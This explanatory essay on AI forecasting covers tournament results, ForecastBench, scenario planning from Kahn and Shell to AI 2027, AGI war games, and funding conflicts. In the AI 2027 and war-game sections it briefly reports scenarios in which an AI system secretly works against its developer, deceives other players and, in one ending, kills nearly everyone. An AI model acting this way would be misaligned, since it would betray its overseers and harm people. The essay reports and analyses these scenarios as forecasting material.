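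Practical problems may explain some of this. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant said he had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought that 59 questions had spread the debate too thinly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his complaint that he couldn't get colleagues to look closely enough at recent progress to see why he thought it was more than hype.

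McCluskey also hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small share of the participants. The experts were also not typical of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and members of that movement have long worried about AI. A panel recruited from the main machine learning conferences might have given different forecasts.

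The experts' prior commitments, the superforecasters' pride in their record and the tournament's team structure may all have made people stubborn, but no one has properly tested these explanations. The episode does show that feedback need not produce agreement, even when everyone can see everyone else's numbers. Sackman's account of Delphi, in which panellists give way to the median, may apply mainly to people who start without a strong opinion.

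Reciprocal scoring didn't settle who was right either. People who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that they may have known one another's views after years of forecasting together.

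Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be almost no evidence in favour of the superforecasters. Someone who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would have assigned 99.62% to survival, and someone who gave 3% would have assigned 97%, a ratio of 1.03.

### Both groups underestimated AI

The nearer questions can do more. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 that had resolved by the middle of 2025. Four of them were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The remaining question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils in the world. The institute listed the probabilities that each group had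 given to what happened in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. For that event, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% gets 0.84, so both groups did far worse than someone who had said 50%. The four questions about test scores were not independent, because three of them depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so missing them is closer to one error than to four. Even so, these superforecasters, who had excellent records, were confident in forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

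The experts' more accurate AI forecasts don't necessarily mean that they understood AI better. The same participants also forecast climate technology, and the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. That made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, where progress was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Overall, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

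Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, though, they failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock had reported almost the same thing about his experts in 2005. The choice of questions favored the algorithms somewhat, since many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no sign that the median beat the trend algorithm.

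The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whom to believe about 2100, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Machines join the tournament

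The systems that surprised these forecasters can now compete with them. The institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which AI systems and people forecast the same kinds of question. A program generates some of the questions, which are about data series such as share prices or economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. All are about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training.

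When the test began in 2024, superforecasters were clearly ahead of the AI models. A later update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would catch up in late 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

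In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from markets.

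"Indistinguishable" may only mean there is too little data to show a difference. The comparison is also indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has estimated statistically how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to this frozen comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an obvious interest, but the objection is sound. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), it also pointed out that superforecasters still led on market questions in April, by 80.3 to 75.8, but Cassi's system passed them within three months.

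A more serious objection is that a system can do well on the market questions by repeating the current market price, which entrants receive with each question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared entrants with that strategy. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price. If all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5% significance level. After allowing for this, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between them on these questions may therefore mean that both stayed close to a price set by other people.

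People also stayed ahead for longer in other tests. Metaculus has run contests between AI systems and professional forecasters since 2024, and the professionals won the early ones. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that claims of parity conflicted with the standings in FutureEval, the current version of Metaculus's test. Some of those claims relied on questions that had already resolved, so a system searching the web may have found the answer. In July 2026 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, extrapolated from earlier trends and estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 points and the top professionals 36, with parity about six months away. Several people in the field told its author that this understated recent progress.

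AI forecasts are already good enough to change what a panel is for, whether or not they currently beat human forecasts. The organisers of the extinction tournament couldn't get people to think hard about 59 questions, but a program can answer thousands, update its answers daily and fill in a large cross-impact matrix. Paying experts to estimate next quarter's economic statistics will soon make little sense, if it doesn't already. People are still needed to decide which questions matter and, as long as AI systems rely on market prices, to trade in the markets.

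Pooling AI forecasts needs more care than pooling people's, because many language models have learned from much the same text. An organiser who pushed the models' average forecast towards 0 or 1 could be counting the same evidence several times.

AI systems are approaching the accuracy of human forecasters, but they share a limitation when predicting the arrival of AGI, because their track records cover only questions that resolve within weeks or months. AI systems can't build a longer record by forecasting the events of past decades, since their training data includes what happened.

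## What do AI scenarios and war games owe to Herman Kahn and Shell?

Scenario writers describe how a chain of events might unfold, and game designers ask people to act it out, whereas surveys and tournaments break the future into separate questions. RAND researchers were doing both in the 1950s, and AI forecasters do both now. Some AI forecasters describe one detailed path, as Kahn often did, while others describe several contrasting futures, as the oil company Shell did.

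### Games and scenarios at RAND

In the mid-1950s Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, of RAND's social science division, ran a series of political games. Players played national governments, started from a description of the world in the near future and submitted their moves in writing. Referees rejected moves that a government could not have made. They also acted as "Nature", which supplied events outside any government's control, such as a famine, a leader's death or a new technology.

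These games had no formula for deciding who had won. Goldhamer and Speier valued them largely for what players learned about the pressures and uncertainties of making foreign policy. A different group of players might have ended the same crisis differently, so one game couldn't show which ending was likely.

Kahn's scenarios served a similar purpose on paper. RAND staff took the word "scenario" from Hollywood, where it meant the outline of a film. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn described a series of hypothetical world wars, each fought with the weapons of a different year. He and Anthony Wiener later explained that a scenario should show how a situation might come about step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it or help it along. Writing out these steps might make a planner notice that he had never considered how a war would start.

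In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener extended trends they expected to continue, such as rising incomes and growing scientific knowledge, into a "surprise-free" projection they called the Standard World. They then created eight variations in which the world was more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered. They warned that a future without surprises was very unlikely.

Kahn therefore didn't always rely on one story, but his variations all departed from a standard, which readers could easily treat as the forecast. The book's separate list of "very likely" innovations, fewer than half of which came true, gave them more reason to do so.

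### Shell's contrasting futures

According to Rejeski and Olson, a group at Royal Dutch Shell brought Kahn's scenarios into the company in the late 1960s. The French government had also used scenarios since the 1950s, so Kahn wasn't the only possible source. Pierre Wack, a Frenchman who became the best-known member of the group, found that an early set of scenarios didn't help managers because it only combined high and low values of obvious uncertainties.

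In his later sets of scenarios, Wack separated what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen. He compared the bound-to-happen events to the floods that are certain to come downstream a few days after heavy monsoon rain at the head of the Ganges. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, describes the futures that Shell's planners prepared for oil. In some, the producing countries restricted supply, while in another there was no crisis and growth continued. Wack argued that this crisis-free future needed three miracles at once: enormous new discoveries, producing countries willing to pump oil against their own interests, and no accident or conflict that would use up the small spare capacity.

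Shell's planners generally didn't attach probabilities to these futures, because managers might have planned for the most likely one and ignored the rest. *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter in an OTexts online textbook, contrasts scenarios, each of which may be improbable, with Delphi, whose organisers want a likely outcome.

Rejeski and Olson credit the exercise with persuading Shell to diversify its sources of oil before the embargo of 1973–74, and with preparing it better than its competitors for the price collapse of the 1980s. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and nobody knows what Shell would have done without the scenarios. The US National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA 2016) concedes that the benefits of such work are indirect and hard to measure, even at Shell. *Polyscene* also notes mixed evidence on whether scenario planning reduces biases such as tunnel vision.

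A scenario without probabilities doesn't show whether a precaution is worth the money. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on storage to avoid losing $100 million in an embargo. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of an embargo is above 10%. A scenario can make managers notice the danger, but they still have to decide whether its probability is above 10%.

### A set of futures from one model

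*The Limits to Growth* also presented a set of scenarios, although it became famous for one. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a computer model called World3, which linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the standard run, industry depleted these resources and had to spend more and more to obtain what remained. Industrial output fell, followed by population. When the team doubled the initial stock of resources, rising pollution caused the collapse instead. Population and industry stabilised only when the team assumed strict limits on their growth.

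The arithmetic behind the book's warnings about resources is simple. If a reserve would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r each year, the reserve lasts

ln(1 + rs) ÷ r years.

The book gave chromium as an example. Known reserves would last 420 years at the current rate of use, but use was growing by 2.6% a year, which cut this to 95 years. Even five times as much chromium would last only 154 years.

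In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex, including the economist Christopher Freeman, published a long critique of the model. Freeman called it "Malthus with a computer", after the economist who had expected population to outrun food. The group mainly objected that the model's assumptions had fixed its results. The model allowed population and industry to grow exponentially, but not the technologies for finding resources and controlling pollution. When the Sussex researchers let these technologies improve by a per cent or two each year, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

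The chromium example shows how much depends on this choice. If industry learned to use 2.6% less chromium per product each year, total use would stop growing and the reserve would last the full 420 years. At 3%, total use would shrink by about 0.4% a year and the reserve would never run out.

The MIT team replied that nobody could assume technology would improve exponentially for ever on a finite planet. This was fair, but it supported the critics' more general point, because each side obtained the future it expected by choosing which quantities could keep growing. A dozen runs of the same model aren't a dozen independent pieces of evidence, because they share the equations that produce the result. The runs were still useful for finding which assumptions mattered most.

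### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Psychologists found a different problem with scenarios. In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year.

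The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters therefore gave the combined scenario more than three times the probability of one of its parts.

This can't be right, because

P(suspension) = P(invasion and suspension) + P(suspension without invasion).

The last term can be zero but never negative, so adding an event to a story cannot raise its probability, though it may make the story more convincing by supplying a cause. The effect was smaller in another pair of questions. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and gave the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a probability of 0.36%.

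No one contradicted themselves in this experiment, because different people answered the two versions. Some of those asked only about the suspension may not have thought of an invasion, a plausible cause. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and the story gave the second group useful information. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of judging how probable it is.

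In his essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the experiment to futurists, suggesting that they may produce detailed future histories that seem far more plausible than they should. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The scenario's ending could still be likely, though, because other paths may lead to it.

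### The making of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote his first well-known AI scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021 for a workshop run by AI Impacts. In an interview with Sun, he recalled that participants had understood the task differently. Some wrote fiction about a character's day in the 2030s. He wrote a dated timeline beginning in the present because he wanted to forecast what would happen.

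After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* says its scenario drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues wrote it one period at a time, asking what would follow from the events so far. After reaching an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style.

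The story follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. According to *AI 2027*, Inference Magazine's review of the scenario, automated research engineers arrive by January 2027, human researchers stop contributing by June, and by September AI research is moving 50 times faster than in 2025. China and the United States are racing each other. The company then finds evidence that its most advanced system is working against it.

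The story splits into two endings at this point. In the "race" ending, the company continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to safer systems, and a small group of people gains enormous power over the future. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

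Like Kahn's scenarios, *AI 2027* traces a detailed sequence of events, and it splits into two endings late in the story. Both endings assume that AI will automate research by 2027, so they offer no alternative to a reader who doubts it. The project partly remedied this by offering prizes for the best competing scenarios.

*AI 2027* also had a more ambitious purpose than Kahn's or Shell's scenarios. It describes its goal as "predictive accuracy", while stating that it shows only one of many possible futures. Its dates and numbers let other people grade it, but they also led readers to think its writers expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 the project added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single year the writers considered most likely, and that their median estimates for AGI were somewhat later.

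These two statements can both be true. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't pass 50% until 2029. A story has to have AGI arrive in one particular year, so it can't show this uncertainty.

### The dispute over the timeline model

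The project published a quantitative model alongside the story to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version of the model used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts. The modellers estimated how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder and how quickly it was doubling.

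They gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take about 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take

10d(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 10d. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model. One of the main complaints was that the starting point hardly matters with a curve of this kind. The following calculation shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

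| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 minute | 60 months | 34 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

An AI system that could manage only one-second tasks would be more than four years behind one that could manage hour-long tasks if the doubling time stayed constant, but only 15 months behind if the doubling time kept shrinking. The assumed curve therefore largely determines the forecast date, much as the Sussex critics had said of World3. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data poorly, and found that the code left out a calculation that the written explanation described.

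Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, acknowledged and corrected some of the errors but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that people can, in effect, work on tasks of any length, so AI could never match them if its horizon kept doubling at a constant rate, because the horizon would always be finite. He also argued that people who plan for AGI to arrive late are relying on a judgement about timelines too, on no better evidence.

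Lifland's first argument gives a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but not to expect it now or at 10% per doubling. Later measurements offer him some support. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's December 2025 estimate for one AI system was nearly five hours, above the exponential trend, but a single result can't establish which curve is right.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a replacement model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original had, mainly because the modellers assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Titotal had shown that the original forecast was fragile, but not that a later date was correct. The modellers had at least published enough for an outsider to find their mistakes, which was never possible with the reasoning behind most of Kahn's numbers.

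### Games about AGI

In *Intelligence Rising*, a game developed by Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge and others, players represent countries and AI companies. They decide which technologies to develop, what to announce and whether to cooperate, and facilitators decide the results. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues reviewed the facilitators' experience of 43 games. Teams often raced one another and neglected safety, and they struggled to cooperate, especially if they left it until late in the game.

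This is useful evidence about how people behave in such a game. But facilitators' observations aren't a controlled experiment, and the designers' expectations about AI shaped the available technologies and the rewards for developing them. If the rules give a large advantage to the first team to build powerful AI, races in all 43 games may reflect the rules more than how governments would behave. A better test would change one rule, such as whether teams can inspect one another's work, and compare the results.

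In the AI Futures Project's exercises, participants play company leaders and governments, and one person plays the AI systems. In Goldhamer and Speier's game, the referees introduced new technology as part of Nature. In the AI exercises, the technology can have its own goals and deceive the other players. This makes the game more relevant to fears about AI, but also more dependent on one person's idea of how AI would behave. The exercises informed *AI 2027*, so their resemblance to the scenario isn't independent support for it.

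RAND held its own AGI exercises in 2024. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The finding is modest, but it suggests that officials may struggle to agree on a plan before they agree on a definition.

RAND called these the "Day After AGI" exercises. It had used the "Day After" name in the 1990s for exercises led by Roger Molander, in which participants faced a future nuclear crisis and then returned to the present to discuss what the government should have done beforehand. The shared institution and name make this the clearest case of descent among the AI games. *Intelligence Rising* and the AI Futures Project's exercises also use war-gaming, but the practice had spread well beyond RAND, so their resemblance to Goldhamer and Speier's games is weaker evidence of descent.

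### Several futures for AI

Governments and policy institutes have mostly followed Shell. Before its AI safety summit in 2023, the British government published five scenarios for 2030, including one called "AI Disappoints". They differed in how capable AI became, who controlled it, how safe it was and how widely people used it. In 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described four possible courses for AI to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

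*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, combines the two traditions. It offers several contrasting scenarios, each with two endings. In "Plateau", AI systems run out of good training data and still make basic reasoning mistakes, American investment stalls, and Europe benefits from smaller, cheaper models. When explaining its methods, CFG cites Shell's 2025 energy scenarios as an example and distinguishes its approach from Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which is a single narrative. The link to Shell is therefore documented, whereas *AI 2027* can be traced to a writing exercise and looks more like a reinvention of Kahn's method.

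Presenting several scenarios protects readers from mistaking one story for the future, but it can lead them to wrongly think the set covers every possibility. Readers may also assume that four scenarios deserve equal weight, when one might be ten times as likely as another. Computers can now produce much larger sets. *Polyscene* describes a program that explores possible chains of events within a fixed budget and writes a scenario for every combination it can reach. This may uncover possibilities that a small team would miss, but Shell's managers needed a handful of scenarios they could remember.

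Sarma and colleagues recommend treating even numerical AGI forecasts somewhat as Shell treated its scenarios. They say planners should prepare for futures that are plausible, serious and neglected instead of arguing over exact probabilities. They also want clear triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This approach is sensible for cheap precautions, but expensive ones still require a judgement about likelihood, as the oil embargo shows.

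### Turning scenarios into questions

In 2020 J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners would write several scenarios, then ask forecasters clusters of questions whose answers would give early signs of which scenario was emerging. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes how Foretell, the platform that later became INFER, began applying this method. Foretell's staff divided a large issue into drivers, which influence its direction, and signals, which are events or measurements that show how a driver is changing.

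RAND and Metaculus developed the idea further in 2026 as integrated strategic forecasting. Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus set out five steps:

1. Project managers and policymakers agree on the issue, the period and the purpose of the work.
2. Experts write scenarios and divide them into drivers and signals. They then turn the signals into questions that somebody can resolve, and keep those whose answers would be most useful.
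3. The team arranges the questions on a map that shows which signals and drivers they belong to, and decides which matter most.
4. Forecasters answer the questions. The team feeds their probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios, and reconsiders a scenario when an answer contradicts one of its assumptions.
5. The team briefs policymakers as questions resolve, then repeats the process in time for their next round of planning.

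RAND gives a military example of this kind of breakdown. A planner deciding how to position NATO forces in Poland might ask whether Russia will invade one of the Baltic states by 2027. One smaller question within that is how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ended.

Suppose experts give a certain AI system an 80% chance of appearing by next year in an "acceleration" scenario and a 20% chance in a "plateau" scenario. If the system appears, the odds of acceleration relative to plateau rise by a factor of four. If it doesn't, they fall by the same factor. This calculation works even if other futures are possible.

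But the 80% and the 20% are opinions and, as with Metaculus's conditional pairs, nobody can check the one whose scenario didn't happen. Several signals may also share a cause, so a team that multiplied the odds by four for each one would become overconfident. And if none of the scenarios matches the real future, the signals can only show which one fits best.

There is little evidence that the combined method works. Tournaments have shown that good forecasters can answer short-range questions well, but not that those questions will identify the right scenario or improve a policy. Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman call their approach exploratory. A useful trial would give some planning teams scenarios alone and others the full procedure, then compare how soon each team noticed that its assumptions were wrong.

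Policymakers would also have to use the results. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, by fp21, a group that studies how governments make foreign policy, cites research that found officials had essentially ignored the forecasts from the US intelligence community's tournament and a similar project. Integrated strategic forecasting addresses this by involving policymakers from the start and timing briefings to suit their decisions. RAND offers the method as an advisory service and gets the forecasts from commercial platforms or chosen panels.

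## Who pays the forecasters, and does it bias them?

Like RAND, most postwar futurists needed clients. Forecasters who depend on somebody else's money have a conflict of interest if they stand to gain more from one answer than another. To show bias, a critic also has to find that the money changed something, for example that somebody adjusted a forecast to suit a sponsor or withheld an unwelcome result.

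### Contracts and repeat business

The Air Force paid for much of RAND's early work and was still paying for research on Delphi in 1974. The institutes that RAND's researchers founded had to find money elsewhere. The Institute for the Future began with foundation grants, then came to depend on contracts with companies and government agencies. Kahn's Hudson Institute sold studies to both.

These contracts kept much of the work from the public. According to Sackman, a substantial number of the several hundred Delphi studies done by then were proprietary or otherwise inaccessible. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep forecasts from their competitors. But if clients publish only the forecasts that help them, the public record will be biased even when every forecaster is honest.

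Clients could also prefer agreeable conclusions. Rejeski and Olson recall that economists, business leaders and politicians had no trouble with Kahn's scenarios of rapid growth, while most of them rejected the gloom of *The Limits to Growth*. Critics complained that futurists' predictions suited their existing policy preferences too well. This doesn't show that Kahn changed a forecast to win a contract, since he may already have been an optimist and clients may have sought him out for that reason.

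The Office of Technology Assessment is a clearer case of pressure from a patron. Congress closed it in 1995, acting on members' suspicion that its studies had a liberal bias. Whether or not the suspicion was correct, other advisers to Congress could see that an unwelcome conclusion might put their own work at risk.

Clients of long-range forecasters also have to decide whether to come back before they know if the forecast was any good. A client who renews a contract every year will do so 19 times before a 20-year forecast comes due. In the meantime, the client can judge only whether the report was clear and the meetings were useful. Sackman thought people bought Delphi studies because they wanted systematic expert opinion and the method was convenient, cheap and simple. Kaiser Aluminum gave away copies of the game *Future* as promotional gifts, so it didn't need the game's probabilities to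 be accurate.

Sackman's report is the best evidence that sponsored research need not reach a conclusion that favours the sponsor. The Air Force paid for it through Project RAND, its research contract with the organisation that had invented Delphi. Barry Boehm, a colleague at RAND, had pressed for the study because he thought it long overdue. RAND staff argued over the draft in two "adversary" seminars, and Peter Weiner, who oversaw the final version, insisted on more balance. Sackman wrote that he had nevertheless been free to develop his own position, and in the published report he told institutions to stop using conventional Delphi.

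RAND had less to lose by then, because Helmer and Gordon had left six years earlier and taken the method with them. The Air Force also had a good reason to want the truth, since its planners might have used Delphi themselves. A sponsor who intends to act on a forecast will suffer if it is wrong, but one who mainly wants to show it to others, such as investors or voters, may be satisfied if it is persuasive.

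### One large donor

Much of today's AI forecasting depends on philanthropy, especially Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It mostly directs money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains the new name as a sign that it increasingly works with other donors too. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion across all causes.

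The table below adds up grants listed by Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Epoch AI's *Funders*. The totals are minimums, because some of the lists end in 2025.

| Recipient | Total | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $1.5 million | General support, and $345,000 for its survey of AI researchers |
| Metaculus | $11.9 million | Development of its forecasting website |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $17.7 million | Research on forecasting, and $1.1 million for its panel of AI experts |
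| RAND | $32.0 million | Policy training and research on technology and security |
| Epoch AI | $47.8 million | General support, and tracking of data centres |

This comes to about $111 million, or $79 million without the gifts to RAND, which were not specifically for forecasting. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a 2023 gift of $5.5 million that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend as he chose. Matheny had worked at IARPA, which paid for Tetlock's geopolitical tournament, and at the Georgetown centre where Foretell began. The people who fund, run and use forecasting projects often know one another, which helps projects get started but makes it harder to find outsiders to judge them.

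Epoch appears to rely heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. Counting only gifts of $70,000 or more whose amounts Epoch discloses, Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the money, nearly half of it in a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026. These figures leave out contract income, so Epoch's true dependence is lower, but it would still struggle to replace such a large donor.

Some of this money paid for forecasts that the donor itself wanted to use. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, a $5.5 million grant in 2022 was meant to give Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded better tools for planning, including for extreme risks from AI. Coefficient Giving also says its staff often forecast the results of their own grants and check those forecasts later. A donor that uses forecasts to help decide where to spend money has the same reason to want accuracy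 that the Air Force had in 1974.

Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2025) had advertised Coefficient Giving grants of $100,000 to $1 million for AI systems that improve forecasts, with a deadline only two months before the fund closed.

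Another charity, EA Funds, is starting a fund that will support forecasting alongside its main subjects, AI safety and governance. Forecasters who once applied to people interested in forecasting for its own sake may increasingly have to apply to people whose main job is to make AI safer. They also have few alternatives, which gives them more reason to please the donors they have. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a discussion of a small group that built forecasting tools, includes the complaint that two funders interested in such work both closed "fairly quickly".

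### Scenario writers who recommend policies

The AI Futures Project has different donors. It says most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an individual donor it doesn't name. In a funding appeal, it reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the fund, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists efforts to restrict AI among his priorities.

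The project recommends restrictions too. Its second major scenario, *AI 2040*, describes a joint American and Chinese effort to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Such measures are more urgent if AGI is only a few years away, so the writers and at least one of their main donors have an interest in early dates for AGI.

Their forecasts have not simply followed that interest. In December 2025, three months after announcing the new funding, the project pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three years. That revision is hard to reconcile with the idea that the writers choose whatever dates would best serve their campaign. It doesn't prove that donors have no influence, though, because outside critics had made the original dates harder to defend.

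Readers can look up what Tallinn wants and discount the project's conclusions accordingly, but they can't do this for an unnamed donor, so any influence that donor has is harder to assess.

### The FrontierMath episode

The most serious recent dispute about money and AI measurement involved Epoch, OpenAI and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch collected from mathematicians to test AI systems. Forecasters use results from such tests to project progress and settle forecasting questions, so a compromised test would mislead them too.

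OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed did not know this. The arrangement became public only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier systems had solved fewer than 2%.

Access of this kind could inflate a score if a company trained a model on the solutions, or if it tested many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to do best, even without training on the problems. OpenAI had promised Epoch that it would not train on the problems, but outsiders had only the companies' word for this.

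Tamay Besiroglu and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch wrote in a January 2025 clarification that Epoch should have been more open with the contributors, and that its agreement with OpenAI had limited what it could reveal. Epoch also prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model solved only about 10%. But OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems, so a score lower than OpenAI's doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

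Concealing OpenAI's role was wrong, whatever the cause of o3's score. Mathematicians who objected to helping an AI company had no chance to refuse, and readers could not take that role into account. But nobody has shown that the money or the access distorted the result.

Epoch AI's current practices address part of the problem. It publishes a list of its larger engagements with companies, requires editorial control over what it publishes, and promises to disclose sponsorship and agreements giving companies access to data. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, which uses problems that mathematicians have not yet solved. Companies therefore cannot obtain the solutions in advance, although somebody still has to write a program to check answers.

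OpenAI has continued to work with Epoch, including in 2026 on an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program to check answers to the open problems. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also worked with Epoch, mostly on testing models or developing tests. Epoch discloses these arrangements but not how much the companies paid, so outsiders can't tell how much money it would lose by offending one of them.

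Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and chip companies. It argues that any gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it also means that an organisation that measures AI progress will be richer if investors believe progress is fast. The shares are part of a diversified portfolio and probably have little effect on its judgement, but selling them would remove this possible source of bias.

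### AI companies that measure themselves

Companies that build AI also forecast it. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of these companies expect AGI within one to four years. These leaders may know more than outsiders, but they also have to raise money and recruit staff, which is easier if a great breakthrough seems close.

A company may want to exaggerate what its AI can do to impress investors, but play it down to persuade regulators that the same system is safe and unremarkable. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate before sharing data on how much of their research AI has automated, because they worry about competitors, regulation and their reputations. Since these incentives conflict, we can't correct a company's forecast just by moving its date a few years later.

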